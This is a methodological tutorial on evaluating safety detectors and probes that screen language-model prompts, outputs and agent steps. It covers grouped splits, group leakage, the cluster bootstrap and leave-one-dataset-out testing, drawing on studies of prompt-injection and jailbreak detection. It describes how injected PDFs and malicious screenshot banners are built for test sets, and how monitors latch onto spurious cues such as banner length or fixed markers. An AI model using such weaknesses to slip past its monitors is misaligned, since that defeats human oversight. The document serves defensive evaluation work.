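# Evaluating detectors when test prompts are related: grouped splits, the cluster bootstrap and stratification by length

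## Detectors, their test sets and prompts that share a source

A detector is a classifier that gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Developers of systems based on large language models use detectors to check prompts before they reach the model, to catch those that seek help with a crime or carry a hidden instruction, and to check the model's output for harmful or false answers. A detector can also check every step taken by an agent, which is a model that acts over many steps by browsing or calling software tools. Researchers test a detector by running it on labelled data. Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so researchers mostly have to create these data by taking a limited number of documents, questions or scenarios and making many variants of each. A test set of 2,000 scored items, called rows, may therefore come from only 200 documents.

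### What a detector computes

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in text that a model will process, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. One defence is a text classifier that screens each input before the model receives it. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained several such classifiers, from a logistic regression on word frequencies to fine-tuned neural networks. The logistic regression gave a score of 0.850 to a harmless request for help writing a hijacking-resistant system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model). That score is above the 0.518 threshold they had tuned on validation data, so the classifier would block the request.

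A linear probe works on the model's internal numbers instead of the text. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes at each layer a vector for every token (a word or part of a word); these vectors are its hidden states. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest form. The probe takes the hidden states x₁ … xₙ from one middle layer, multiplies each by a learned weight vector w, averages the results over the n tokens, adds a constant b and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

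score = σ( (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The monitored model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

Of the common designs, a prompted language model takes the most compute. A second model receives a fixed instruction and the suspect input, and answers whether the input is an attack. This yes-or-no verdict can be treated as a score of 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues also combine a probe with a prompted language model. The probe decides the clear cases, and the language model handles inputs with scores in the middle range, about 8% of inputs in one configuration.

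### Detection rate, false positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a test set has four injected prompts with scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five clean prompts with scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The threshold is 0.5.

The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of positive rows that the detector flags. Here it is 3/4, or 75%, so the miss rate is 25%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign rows that the detector flags, here 1/5, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

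AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive row scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 positive-negative pairs. The injected prompts at 0.95 and 0.80 each score above all five negatives, the one at 0.60 scores above four, and the one at 0.30 scores above two and ties with one. The total is 16.5 out of 20, so the AUROC is 0.825. A detector that guesses at random would get 0.5.

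In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) hid instructions in PDF files and ran a detector on 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones. The detector flagged 971 of the injected files (a detection rate of 99.8%) and 78 of the harmless ones (an FPR of 4.0%). Its AUROC, computed from the full set of scores, was 0.998.

Even a detector with an FPR of a few per cent can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculated precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, for their best neural classifier. It fell from 0.893 with nine benign inputs per injection to 0.070 with 999. Detection rate and FPR do not depend on this mix, so they are good measures to report for a manufactured test set, where the researcher chose the mix. AUROC can also mislead about performance at the FPRs where a detector must operate. Two of Shire and Kim's neural classifiers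 had AUROCs of 0.9983 and 0.9974, yet the second ranked inputs better in the region where the FPR is below 10%. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report the detection rate at 1% FPR alongside AUROC because a deployed monitor runs at about that FPR.

### How one source becomes many rows

Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated one-page memos, invoices, handouts and similar documents, copied them, and wrote a hidden instruction into each copy, for instance in white text or outside the visible page. They also made harmless variants of the same documents as controls. The clean and injected versions of a document share nearly all their visible content by design, so that a comparison within a pair holds topic and layout fixed. Their detector scored the injected file above its matched control in all 973 test pairs. However, the 2,919 test files come from only roughly 500 documents,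 assuming the test set matches the whole collection's average of about six files per document.

In tests of detectors that judge answers, the number of rows grows faster. A researcher puts one question to several models, or to one model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words, and every answer becomes a row. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, built a hold-out set from 1,400 source items by sending each item to four models, at two settings of randomness, under four attack techniques. These included breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking sub-questions and working up to it over several turns. This would have produced 44,800 answers, but some calls failed and 42,899 remained. Each answer kept the label that the source benchmark gave the original prompt, and nobody relabelled the individual answers. The rows from one item, up to 32 of them,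 therefore share a label as well as a subject.

The number of rows per prompt varies widely in their training data. Running 5,406 prompts through the full set of models and techniques yielded 537,477 rows, about 99 per prompt. Another 4,562 prompts yielded 25,739 rows, fewer than six per prompt.

For agents, the natural unit is the trajectory, the sequence of steps in one task. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, replayed 80 recorded web-browsing trajectories of 3 to 24 steps and scored every step. Steps in one trajectory share a task and a growing history of actions. The same 80 trajectories were also used in the clean condition and every attack condition, and a fixed random seed helped determine the injection for each. Reusing a seed can make examples related even when they share no document. If seed 7 sets the layout and filler text in both the clean and injected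 runs, the two outputs resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Rows can also be related without being copies. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of hallucination detection (catching a model's false statements), uses a dataset with several questions about the same person. No question repeats, but questions about the same person share words and facts, and the model's hidden states for them are similar. In *The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of attacks that extract confidential text from a model's context, each positive row combines a protected text with an attack template. Each positive row is therefore related to the rows that share its text and to a different set of rows that share its template.

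A cluster is the set of all rows that share a source and so cannot be treated as independent. The following counts show how much the number of rows can differ from the number of sources.

| Data | Source of a cluster | Sources | Rows | Rows per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim, prompts in altered formats | seed prompt | 666 | 1,998 | 3 |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian, all files | base document | 4,983 | 29,322 | 5.9 |
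| Li and colleagues, one condition | trajectory | 80 | 726 | 9.1 |
| Jeon and colleagues, hold-out set | benchmark item | 1,400 | 42,899 | 30.6 |
| Jeon and colleagues, training data | source prompt | 9,968 | 563,216 | 56.5 |

### A running example

Suppose a team wants to test a detector for prompt injection and collects 200 base documents. For each document, it writes five clean prompts and five injected ones, and it reuses none of the wording across documents. The dataset then has 2,000 rows, 1,000 of each class, in 200 clusters of ten.

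The team then makes a grouped 80/20 split, which assigns whole clusters to training or test. The training set gets 160 documents with 1,600 rows, and the test set gets 40 documents with 200 clean and 200 injected prompts. AUROC on this test set averages over 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of rows, but that count overstates the evidence because the rows come from only 40 documents.

### Bias, interval width and what the detector reads

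Suppose the detector reaches an AUROC of 0.97 with a narrow confidence interval. There are three different reasons to doubt this result, and people often confuse them.

A detector's score may be too high because the training data contained close relatives of the test prompts. This is called group leakage, and a grouped split addresses it. The confidence interval may be too narrow because the test rows resemble one another and so carry less information than the same number of unrelated rows. The design effect measures this loss, and resampling whole clusters, or otherwise treating the cluster as the unit, accounts for it. The detector may also respond to something other than the injected instruction, such as the extra length that an instruction adds to a prompt. Neither of the first two remedies tests for this, which requires control inputs that differ from the attacks in the relevant property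 and in as little else as possible.

Using a grouped split to remove leakage can make the interval problem worse. If the team in the running example had assigned each row to training or test separately, each document would have had about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of its ten rows in the test set. The 400 test rows would then have come from about 179 documents, two or so from each. The grouped split draws 400 rows from only 40 documents, ten from each. If the team uses the grouped split but still computes its intervals as if rows were independent, the error in those intervals grows even though the leakage is gone.

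Shire and Kim kept every paraphrase and disguised version of a seed prompt in one partition, which is the right protection against leakage. They computed confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data with replacement and records how much the metric varies, but they resampled single examples rather than groups of related prompts. That is defensible for separate prompts from public collections. On their set of 666 seed prompts in three altered formats each, however, it would count three versions of one prompt as three independent observations. Jeon and colleagues also kept all rows with the same question together when they split their training data. They report bootstrap intervals from 1,000 resamples but do not state whether they resampled rows or source items, which could matter a good deal with 30 rows per item.

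If the team resampled whole documents after a random split, the interval would have a more realistic width, but the score would still be too high because the split leaks.

Li and colleagues handled both problems, but their probe's high AUROC still did not show that it recognised malicious text. They trained a linear probe to recognise browsing steps in which an attacker's banner appears on the screenshot. They split by trajectory and resampled trajectories, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.991 to 1.000. Then they replaced the malicious text with gibberish of the same length, font, colour and position. The probe separated gibberish banners from clean steps equally well, at 0.998. When they compared malicious banners directly with gibberish ones, the AUROC was 0.489, about what guessing would give.

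The evidence is too weak to conclude that the probe ignores meaning. The direct comparison had only 20 steps on each side, and its interval runs from 0.327 to 0.647. Malicious banners also scored higher than banners with ordinary, harmless instructions more often than not (AUROC 0.718, interval 0.585 to 0.867). But the 0.998 is not evidence that the probe recognises malicious content, since a banner of nonsense produces the same figure.

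A grouped split cannot catch this kind of failure, because the misleading cue is present in every cluster. Thienpreecha and Subramanian's generator wrapped each hidden instruction in a fixed marker, which they needed for checking the files. Although they kept related documents together when splitting the data, a classifier that used only word frequencies in the extracted text achieved perfect scores on documents it had never seen. The marker and other artificial phrases were among its most heavily weighted features.

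Retraining on shuffled labels, a common sanity check, also cannot show which difference between the classes a probe has learned. When Li and colleagues did this, their probe's AUROC on the true test labels fell to 0.492, so memorised noise is an unlikely explanation for the original result. The original probe could still have learned any real difference between the classes, including a banner of any kind. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which probes learned trigger words and the typical form of instructions, scored above 98% on data like their training data, and failed to generalise.

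Even if a detector relies on the right property, its measured error rates can be poor estimates. Suppose one of the 40 test documents in the running example is a security manual that quotes attack phrases, and a detector that usually recognises real injections flags all of the manual's five clean prompts. Those false positives add 2.5 percentage points to the measured FPR. If the split had put the manual in the training set, the measured FPR would have been lower by about that much.

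## How prompts from the same source leak into the test set

Suppose the team with 200 base documents had used a random split instead. Each of the 2,000 rows would have had an 80% chance of going to the training set and a 20% chance of going to the test set, whichever document it came from. For any row in the test set, each of the nine other rows from its document, its siblings, would have had the same 80% chance of going to the training set, so on average about seven of them would be there.

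### Almost every test row has a sibling in training

A row from a cluster of m rows has m − 1 siblings. The chance that all of them land in the test set with it is 0.2ᵐ⁻¹, so the chance that at least one is in the training set is

1 − 0.2ᵐ⁻¹

This is 0.80 for clusters of two, 0.96 for clusters of three, 0.998 for clusters of five and about 0.9999995 for the team's clusters of ten. Five-fold cross-validation gives nearly the same figures, because each fold serves once as a test set with 20% of the rows. Even small clusters therefore cause leakage. Shire and Kim's altered prompts come in threes, so a random split would have left only about 4% of the test versions without a relative in training.

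A sibling in the training set affects a test row's score only if the detector learns from it. Training adjusts the detector until the features of the training rows predict their labels. Some of these features belong to the document, such as its names, rare words, layout and subject. For a linear probe, they include the document's effects on the model's hidden states. If most of the document's training rows have the same label, the detector learns to associate the document's features with that label. A test row from the same document shares those features, so its score moves towards that label. If that is also the test row's label, the shift favours a correct answer. This gain in accuracy disappears on documents from outside the dataset, because the detector has not trained on any rows from them.

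Leakage can also make the detector's threshold too low. Suppose the team sets the threshold so that 1% of clean validation prompts exceed it, and those prompts come from the same documents as some training prompts. If the detector has learned to give low scores to familiar clean documents, clean prompts from new documents will tend to score higher than the validation prompts. The FPR in use will then be above 1%.

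### When copying a sibling's label raises the score

How much the copying helps depends on how the labels are arranged within documents. This can be illustrated with an artificial detector, a nearest-neighbour classifier whose only input is the document each row came from. For each test row, it picks a random training row from the same document and returns that row's label. It doesn't use the prompt's text, so on new documents it does no better than chance.

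Suppose a dataset has ten injected prompts from each of 100 documents and ten clean prompts from each of another 100, so that all prompts from one document share a label. Under a random split, a detector that only remembers each document's label would have a measured accuracy of practically 100%, even though it cannot recognise an injection. Jeon and colleagues' hold-out set has the same structure, because all answers to one item share its label.

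The result reverses in the running example, where each document has five clean and five injected prompts. An injected test row has nine siblings, four injected and five clean, so a sibling picked at random has the right label only 4 times in 9 (44%). The same holds for a clean test row, so the detector now does worse than chance. If it takes a majority vote among all the document's training rows, it is right only about 26% of the time, because removing the test row leaves fewer siblings with its label than with the other label. If the team tested each row against all the others, one at a time, the vote would be five to four for the wrong label in every case.

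For a cluster with p positive and q negative rows, m in total, the chance that two different rows have the same label is

[ p(p − 1) + q(q − 1) ] / [ m(m − 1) ]

In a dataset that is balanced overall, two rows from different documents have the same label about half the time. Copying a sibling's label therefore beats chance only if the formula gives more than 0.5. In a cluster of ten, a six-to-four mix gives 0.467, which is below chance, and a seven-to-three mix gives 0.533. A document's identity alone therefore helps the detector only when its rows lean clearly towards one label.

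A real detector also reads the prompt, so a balanced design is unlikely to push it below chance. In the running example, the document's features barely predict the label, so a logistic regression would give them little weight. The below-chance result still shows that siblings in the training set can bias a score in either direction. A random split inflates the score only if test rows have relatives in the training set whose labels match theirs more often than unrelated rows' labels do, and the detector's input reveals the relation.

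Balancing the labels within each document only stops a detector from scoring well by memorising documents. Suppose the team had written 20 injection templates and reused them throughout the 200 documents, so that each template appeared in 50 injected rows and no clean ones. A random split would put every template on both sides, and so would a split by document. A detector could then get a perfect score by memorising 20 phrases and still miss an attack worded differently. Rows that share a template therefore form a second kind of cluster, in which every row has the same label. The attacks in *The Model's Tell* are clustered in both ways, because each is made from a protected text and a template.

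The same thing can happen inside a single document. If its five injected prompts are rewordings of one instruction, the closest match to any of them is usually another injected prompt. A nearest-neighbour classifier that compares wording would then copy the right label, even though the document has equal numbers of both classes.

### Group leakage among other kinds of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields in which leakage had affected 294 papers, a number they regard as a lower bound.

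They distinguish eight types of leakage in three families. In the first, researchers fail to separate training and test data by having no test set, preprocessing the data or selecting features before the split, or leaving duplicates in the dataset. In the second, the model uses inputs it should not have, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure. In the third, the test set does not come from the distribution that the claim is about, because the test data predate the training data, the sampling is biased, or training and test samples depend on each other.

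Group leakage is dependence of this last sort. An exact copy on both sides of the split is a duplicate, which belongs to the first family, and a light paraphrase falls somewhere between the two. Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate dependence with a study of tissue images that had observations of the same patients in both the training and test data. The claim was about predicting gene mutations in new patients, but the test measured performance on patients already in the training data.

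Whether a relation between training and test rows counts as leakage depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count it as leakage if the claim is about data with the same dependence. For example, a detector that guards a help desk with a fixed set of 200 articles will see those articles every day, so they can appear in both training and test data. Attackers will still use their own wording, so a claim about new attacks needs test attacks whose templates are absent from training. If the developer sells the detector to other companies, the documents will be new too, so a claim about those customers also needs test documents that are absent from training.

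Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial mainly for biomedical researchers, say that the unit researchers hold out must match what will be new when the model is deployed. They also warn about averaging results over random splits with different seeds, as researchers often do. The results may hardly vary, but if related examples fall on both sides of every split, the average doesn't measure how well the model performs on unrelated examples.

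### A change in which detector looks better

*When the Wrong Key Wins* directly compares random and grouped splits for hallucination detectors. In its ScientistQA task, a language model picks which of two people fits a description, and a detector must then predict whether the model picked correctly. The grouped split keeps all questions about a person together, in either the training set or the test set.

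The researchers compared two detectors. Their own detector deletes influential keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two answers shifts. It then feeds those shifts and compressed hidden states to a strongly regularised logistic regression. The other detector is a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that takes the model's hidden states directly as input. The following AUROCs come from the paper's table. "Known facts" marks the questions for which a separate check indicated that the model knew the facts about both people.

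| Model and questions | Perturbation, grouped | Perturbation, random | MLP, grouped | MLP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known facts | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama, all | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, known facts | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral, all | 0.739 | 0.789 | 0.585 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, known facts | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen, all | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.565 | 0.783 |

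Under the grouped split, the perturbation detector leads the MLP by 14 to 17 points in every row. Under the random split, its lead is never more than 2.4 points, and the MLP leads in two rows. A reader who saw only the random splits would conclude that the two detectors are about equally good and might well choose the MLP, because it doesn't require running the model repeatedly on altered questions.

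*When the Wrong Key Wins* argues that a detector reading hidden states can use patterns specific to a person. If the model is usually wrong about one scientist, the detector can predict an error just by recognising that scientist. The perturbation detector relies largely on changes that follow a deletion, which probably reveal less about who the question concerns. The paper does not report how often questions about one person share a label, so this explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

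The figures also need some care because the paper's text and table disagree. For the MLP on Llama, the grouped AUROCs are 0.730 and 0.646 in the text but 0.765 and 0.626 in the table. The perturbation detector's smaller gain is 0.6 points in the text, but the table implies 0.9. The text also states that the researchers did not complete this audit for Mistral and Qwen, yet the table has rows for both, including the only two in which the MLP overtakes the perturbation detector. For Llama, both the text and the table show that the MLP gains much more from the random split (between 14 and 18 points) than the perturbation detector does (less than three).

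The two columns for each detector differ in evaluation procedure as well as in how people are assigned. The grouped figures come from five-fold cross-validation, where a detector trained on the other folds scores each question. The random figures are averages over six separate holdouts. Ranking scores from five separately trained detectors together can itself lower AUROC, because one detector's scores may run higher than another's. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise for the MLP, since the perturbation detector's figures hardly changed under the same switch in procedure. But an MLP's scores may vary more from fold to fold, and only a five-fold random split would show how much of the rise comes from the procedure.

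Kapoor and Narayanan found a similar change in research on predicting civil wars. In every paper they reviewed that claimed complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, the result failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

### Leaks through identifiers and duplicates

A split that keeps clusters together needs correct cluster labels. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times for each token. One probe ranked candidate answers to a question, and its first choice was the best answer 66.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for a random pick. Kirin had built the identifiers of the mathematics items from row numbers, which repeated across subjects in the source dataset,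 so 195 items had identifiers that appeared on both sides of the split. Without those items, the accuracy was 62.7%.

The drop of 0.042 is only a rough measure of the leak. Between the two versions of the paper, Kirin also changed the treatment of tied scores, which accounts for 0.006 to 0.008 of the drop. Removing 195 mathematics items may also have changed the difficulty of the test. The 95% intervals Kirin reports for single-layer probes of about this accuracy extend roughly 0.037 to either side.

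Kirin also describes an ordinary case of group leakage in an earlier paper on the same model. Each source item produced several rows, and a random split put siblings of the test rows into training. In a separate error, a scorer was trained on pairs of answers in random order but tested on pairs where the preferred answer always came first, and it had learned a bias towards the first position. Kirin reports that both errors inflated results but does not give the share due to each.

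Correct identifiers don't prevent leakage if different prompts give the detector identical inputs. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned pairs of language models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, and trained probes to tell their hidden states apart. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more models, A and B, on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe that separated A from B could not be detecting dishonesty. Zolfaghari expected this comparison to be uninformative, but the probe's AUROC was close to 1.0.

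A search for the cause turned up duplicates among the probe's inputs. Each input was an average of the hidden states over all tokens, and short or formulaic answers had produced identical or nearly identical averages. Ordinary cross-validation had placed some of these duplicates in different folds, so the probe could match a test vector to a duplicate in the training set. Zolfaghari then grouped the duplicates and kept each group in one fold.

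After this correction the control probe still scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for all five model architectures, so the near-perfect score did not depend on the leak, though the leak was real. Fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace in the hidden states whatever the training data contain, and the control probe had detected that trace. If Zolfaghari had stopped after finding the duplicates, leakage would have seemed to explain the score completely.

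In the same study's main comparison, siblings had opposite labels. Nearly every question supplied one correct and one incorrect answer, so copying the other answer's label would have given the wrong result. Keeping each question's answers together lowered AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.0192 at most. That fits the argument about balanced documents, although scores so close to 1.0 could not have gained much from leakage. Despite the small loss, the probes generalised poorly to reworded questions, where their AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59, although the models in that test may have had different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment.

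### What makes the effect large or small

A random split may not change a score much, even when nearly every test row has rows from the same source in training. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, Kashyap and Wasu (2026) trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to detect whether a place had changed between two dates. They used 2,048 image patches, 16 from each of 128 scenes. With 30% of the data held out at random, a test patch has on average ten or eleven other patches from its scene in the training set.

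Over five seeds, the random split gave an AUROC 0.017 higher on average than a split by scene, but the individual differences ranged from −0.042 to 0.075. Kashyap and Wasu therefore extended the comparison to 30 seeds. The mean AUROC was 0.913 for random splits and 0.903 for splits by scene, and the random split scored higher in 20 of the 30 runs. The runs are not independent trials because each one redivides the same patches, and the researchers do not claim that leakage caused the gap. With data like these, a team that compared one random split with one split by scene could easily have found that the split by scene scored higher.

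Some of that one-point gap may come from differences in the training data rather than from leakage. The grouped split trains on 89 scenes, whereas the random split trains on patches from nearly all 128, and a classifier can learn more from a wider range of scenes. Halving the training data in the grouped setting lowered AUROC by 0.008. The same difference arises for the team in the running example, whose grouped training set covers 160 documents, while a random one would cover all 200. The gap between a random and a grouped score therefore combines the effect of leakage with the effect of training on fewer sources.

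Test items in these datasets so often have a sibling in training that this cannot explain why the effect is large in one dataset and small in another. How often labels agree within a cluster may explain it better. Two patches of one scene need not both have changed, and Kashyap and Wasu do not report how often their labels agree. The classifier's inputs also matter. Theirs uses differences between the two images, and subtracting one image's features from the other's may remove much of what identifies the scene. The perturbation detector in *When the Wrong Key Wins* also relies partly on differences, between before and after a deletion, and it too gained little from the random split.

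The detector's capacity to memorise single examples also matters. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this on 2,047 tabular datasets by adding copies of test rows to the training data. To compare algorithms, Roth divided the average rise in AUROC by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% duplication, this ratio was 0.37 for naive Bayes (a simple method that treats each input separately), 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.90 for random forests, 1.01 for nearest-neighbour classifiers and 1.11 for decision trees with no limit on their growth. The gap between decision trees and logistic regression widened from 0.011 of AUROC at 5% duplication to 0.064 at 30%.

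A linear probe can still memorise documents, even though logistic regression came out near the bottom. Roth's typical dataset had 18 inputs and about 1,900 rows, while the standard feature vector in Kirin's study has 24,576 numbers per answer. A linear classifier with more inputs than training rows can usually fit any set of labels. Kirin limits this for some of the probes by compressing the features before training. An uncompressed probe of that size, trained on the 1,600 training rows of the running example, would have ample capacity to memorise documents.

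More data can reduce the effect. Roth tested copying rows of the rarer class to balance a dataset before splitting it, which leaves copies on both sides of the split. The copying raised AUROC by 0.247 in samples of 50 rows and by 0.069 in samples of 2,000. With more original examples to learn from, a classifier depends less on the copies. This problem is especially relevant to detectors because attacks are often the rarer class.

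These experiments used exact copies, which are easier to match than two prompts that share a document, and Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to text. The one comparison with real groups, on a dataset of advertisement clicks, showed a rise of only 0.01 when rows for the same advertisement could appear in both the training and test sets. Roth could not make many more such comparisons because most public datasets no longer include the columns that identify the source of a row.

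Leakage can also raise the score of a detector with a weak genuine signal more than that of one that is already nearly perfect. In the ScientistQA table, the random split tends to raise each detector's AUROC more where its grouped AUROC is lower. The MLP gains 14 points from a grouped AUROC of 0.765 and 22 points from 0.565, while the perturbation detector gains one point from 0.908 and five from 0.720. But the grouped AUROC does not fully explain the size of the gain. On Qwen, the perturbation detector has a grouped AUROC of 0.720 on all questions and the MLP has 0.713 on the known-facts subset, yet the random split adds 5 points to the perturbation detector's score and 15 to the MLP's.

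## Choosing the cluster and splitting the data

A grouped split keeps related rows together, but rows can be related in several ways. The team has to decide which relationships matter, based on what will be new when the detector is in use. In the version of the running example where the team reuses 20 injection templates across its 200 documents, at least five different splits are reasonable.

| What will be new in use | What to hold out | In the running example |
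|---|---|---|
| Wording, in known documents | single rows | 2 of each document's 10 prompts |
| Documents from the same supplier | whole documents | 40 of 200 documents |
| Attack templates | whole templates | 4 of 20 templates |
| Documents and templates together | both at once | 40 documents and 4 templates |
| The kind of data | a whole dataset | all 2,000 rows, after training on other datasets |

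A good score in one row of the table is weak evidence of a good score in the rows below it. Baygin and colleagues advise researchers to choose the unit before considering the number of folds, the number of repetitions or the classifier.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

All documents in a dataset share its formatting, its way of collecting attacks and often its labelling rule. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) therefore treats the dataset as the cluster. With K datasets, the researcher trains K detectors, each on K − 1 datasets, and tests each one on the dataset left out of its training.

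Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts in 18 public datasets totalling about 105,000 prompts. On the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation gave 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The datasets' official test splits also gave an inflated AUROC of 0.997.

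Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompts, which left 17 datasets. In 11 of these, every prompt has the same label, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the hidden states 89% of the time. But accuracy also falls on held-out datasets that contain both classes. On one where half the prompts are attacks, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test split and 69.1% when the probe was trained without that dataset, although the two figures come from different samples.

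Ranking the scores of 17 separately trained probes together can by itself lower AUROC, which may explain some of the gap. Fomin reports that the best threshold varies widely between the probes. The lower figure is still informative, because a developer who must set one threshold for all customers would face much the same problem.

David and Fomin used LODO to test a possible improvement. They appended a short instruction to each prompt, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. Their 13 benchmarks supplied up to 2,000 prompts each, and nine contained malicious prompts. To get an AUROC even for benchmarks with no benign prompts, they ranked the malicious prompts from each of the nine against the same pool of benign prompts. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual benchmarks.

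| Model | AUROC, plain | AUROC, with instruction | Detection rate at 1% FPR, plain | Detection rate at 1% FPR, with instruction | Benchmarks where AUROC rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% | 8 of 9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% | 6 of 9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% | 8 of 9 |

David and Fomin trust the differences between conditions more than the absolute AUROCs, because the probes from different folds are not calibrated to one another. Averages over benchmarks can also hide large changes on individual benchmarks. A neutral instruction to read the message carefully changed Llama's average AUROC by less than half a point, but it raised the AUROC on one benchmark from 0.80 to 0.89 and lowered it on another from 0.83 to 0.63. On Gemma without any instruction, the probe had an AUROC of 0.960 on a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts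 that try to get a model to break its safety rules) but caught only 7.8% of them at 1% FPR.

How demanding a test LODO is depends on the collection of datasets. Fomin points out that LODO understates the performance loss in deployment if the datasets were built by similar methods, and can understate or overstate it if they do not resemble real traffic.

### From source keys to folds

For a split by document or question, a column in the data may already name the cluster, as the question's identifier did for Jeon and colleagues. But two documents with different identifiers can still be nearly identical. A careful grouped split therefore combines recorded sources with a search for similar text:

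1. Give every row a source key, for example the dataset's name plus the document's identifier.
2. Find pairs of rows with nearly the same text and link them.
3. Link rows that have the same key, and merge all linked rows into connected components, so that any two rows joined by a chain of links end up together.
4. Assign whole components to folds, keeping the classes as balanced as possible.

The usual measure for step 2 is the Jaccard similarity of character shingles. Shingles are all the overlapping strings of a fixed length in a text, so "ignore" has the five-character shingles "ignor" and "gnore". If A and B are the sets of shingles in two rows, their similarity is the share of all shingles that occur in both:

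J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair is easy for 2,000 rows, which make about two million pairs, but Jeon and colleagues' 563,216 training rows would make 159 billion. MinHash avoids most of this work. It uses a hash function to turn each shingle into a number and keeps only the smallest number for each row. Among all the distinct shingles in two rows, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two rows keep the same number only if that shingle is in both, so the chance that their numbers match is exactly J.

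With 100 such functions arranged in 20 bands of five, the program compares two rows fully only if they agree on all five numbers in some band. That happens with probability

1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

which is 0.9996 for J = 0.8, 0.47 for J = 0.5 and 0.05 for J = 0.3. Nearly all close pairs get a full comparison and most distant pairs never do.

Text similarity alone misses many related prompts. Changing one character in the middle of a text of n characters alters five shingles, which gives J = (n − 9)/(n + 1), so a search with a threshold of 0.8 fails to link the two versions if the text is shorter than 49 characters. It also fails to link a clean document to its injected version if the payload is longer than about a quarter of the document. It can miss paraphrases completely. Shire and Kim had a language model write three paraphrases of each seed for two scarce kinds of attack, and such rows make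 up 801 of their 2,070 test injections. The reliable way to link rows like these is to record the seed when the paraphrase is made.

Six rows are enough to show how the steps fit together. Document C is a copy of document B saved under a different name.

| Row | Document | Label | Rows with J of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | clean | none |
| 2 | A | injected | none |
| 3 | B | clean | 4 (0.84), 5 (0.93) |
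| 4 | B | injected | 3 (0.84) |
| 5 | C | clean | 3 (0.93) |
| 6 | D | injected | none |

The merging algorithm, union-find, stores a representative for every row. Each row starts as its own representative, giving 1 2 3 4 5 6. Rows 1 and 2 have the same document, so row 1 becomes the representative of row 2, giving 1 1 3 4 5 6. The link between 3 and 4 gives 1 1 3 3 5 6, and the link between 3 and 5 gives 1 1 3 3 3 6. The three resulting components are {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Rows 4 and 5 are in the same component because both are linked to row 3, even though their similarity to each other is only 0.78 and their document names differ.

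StratifiedGroupKFold, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, does step 4. It starts with the components whose class counts are most uneven and puts each one in the fold that keeps every class most evenly spread. With two folds, {3, 4, 5} goes into the first. Row 6 goes into the second, because the first already has an injected row, and {1, 2} also goes into the second. The first fold then has two clean rows and one injected, and the second has one clean and two injected. Moving row 6 to the first fold would balance the labels within each fold but leave folds of four rows and two. Such compromises are normal when components can't be split. A split by document name alone could have put row 5 in the training set and its near-copy, row 3, in the test set.

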